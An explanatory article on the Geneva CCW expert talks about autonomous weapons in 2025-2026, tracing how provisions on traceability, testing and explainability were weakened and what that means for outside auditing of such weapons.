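The experts in Geneva meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons by adding a protocol for each type. The treaty has 128 member states, according to the Japanese news site jpjj.jp (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the experts were to agree on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding.

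Several parts of the December 2025 draft would be familiar to an auditor. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in ways that include realistic simulations, and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The wording is stronger on incidents, where states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report any use that may have violated the law of armed conflict.

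The draft contains no explicit duty to keep decision records. The duty to investigate arguably implies one, since an investigation needs evidence, but only for incidents that look like violations. That implied duty would not cover decisions to hold fire, which are needed to calculate any error rate. Because the mechanisms are internal, the armed force need not show the evidence to anyone outside it.

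By the final week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the working text also asked for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Britain's delegate explained that "traceable", as a technical term, usually means that a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, and seldom that a weapon can be traced to a responsible person. Such reconstruction would require something close to a decision record, together with the version history. Britain did not object to the idea but thought that "explainability" alone would be clearer. Dropping "traceable" would have been a loss for auditing, because a developer can produce an explanation for a decision even if nobody saved its inputs.

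Delegates also disagreed about how demanding testing should be. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted to keep the word "realistic" in the clause on simulations. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish how a weapon performs. Britain has a point, as a good field exercise can be better evidence than a simulator. Singapore and others wanted weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, which leaves each state to choose its own error limit.

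The draft still included traceability the day before the talks ended. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, and in a second UN transcript Peru welcomed its requirements on "reliability, predictability and traceability". Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September, after stopping the clock to finish that night, and did not add traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria told a later meeting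 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

At the same meeting, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described what remained, saying that measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. That is useful before an attack, but traceability would have helped investigators work out afterwards why the weapon fired.

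The chair also said, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that the group defines these weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself would therefore seem to fall under the definition even if its crew normally keeps it in a manual mode. Certificates could usefully be based on the same principle and cover every mode the machine has, including any automatic mode like the Patriot's.

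Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that limit what an outside auditor could expect. In its view, the text creates no new obligations, each state reviews weapons under its existing duties, and no one has to share source code or training data. Without these, an outside tester can still measure error rates if the state provides the weapon, but cannot check whether the test scenes were in the weapon's training data.

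The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November by giving the experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The experts are also to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

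| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted mandate | Text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

These details come from jpjj.jp, which lists the 2027 sessions for 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September. The November conference endorsed the September elements as the starting point, so a state that wants to restore traceability will have to persuade every other member, including those that wanted it removed. Majorities count for little under this procedure. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, and only five voted against, but these included the United States and Russia. If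 the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, it will bind only the states that join it.
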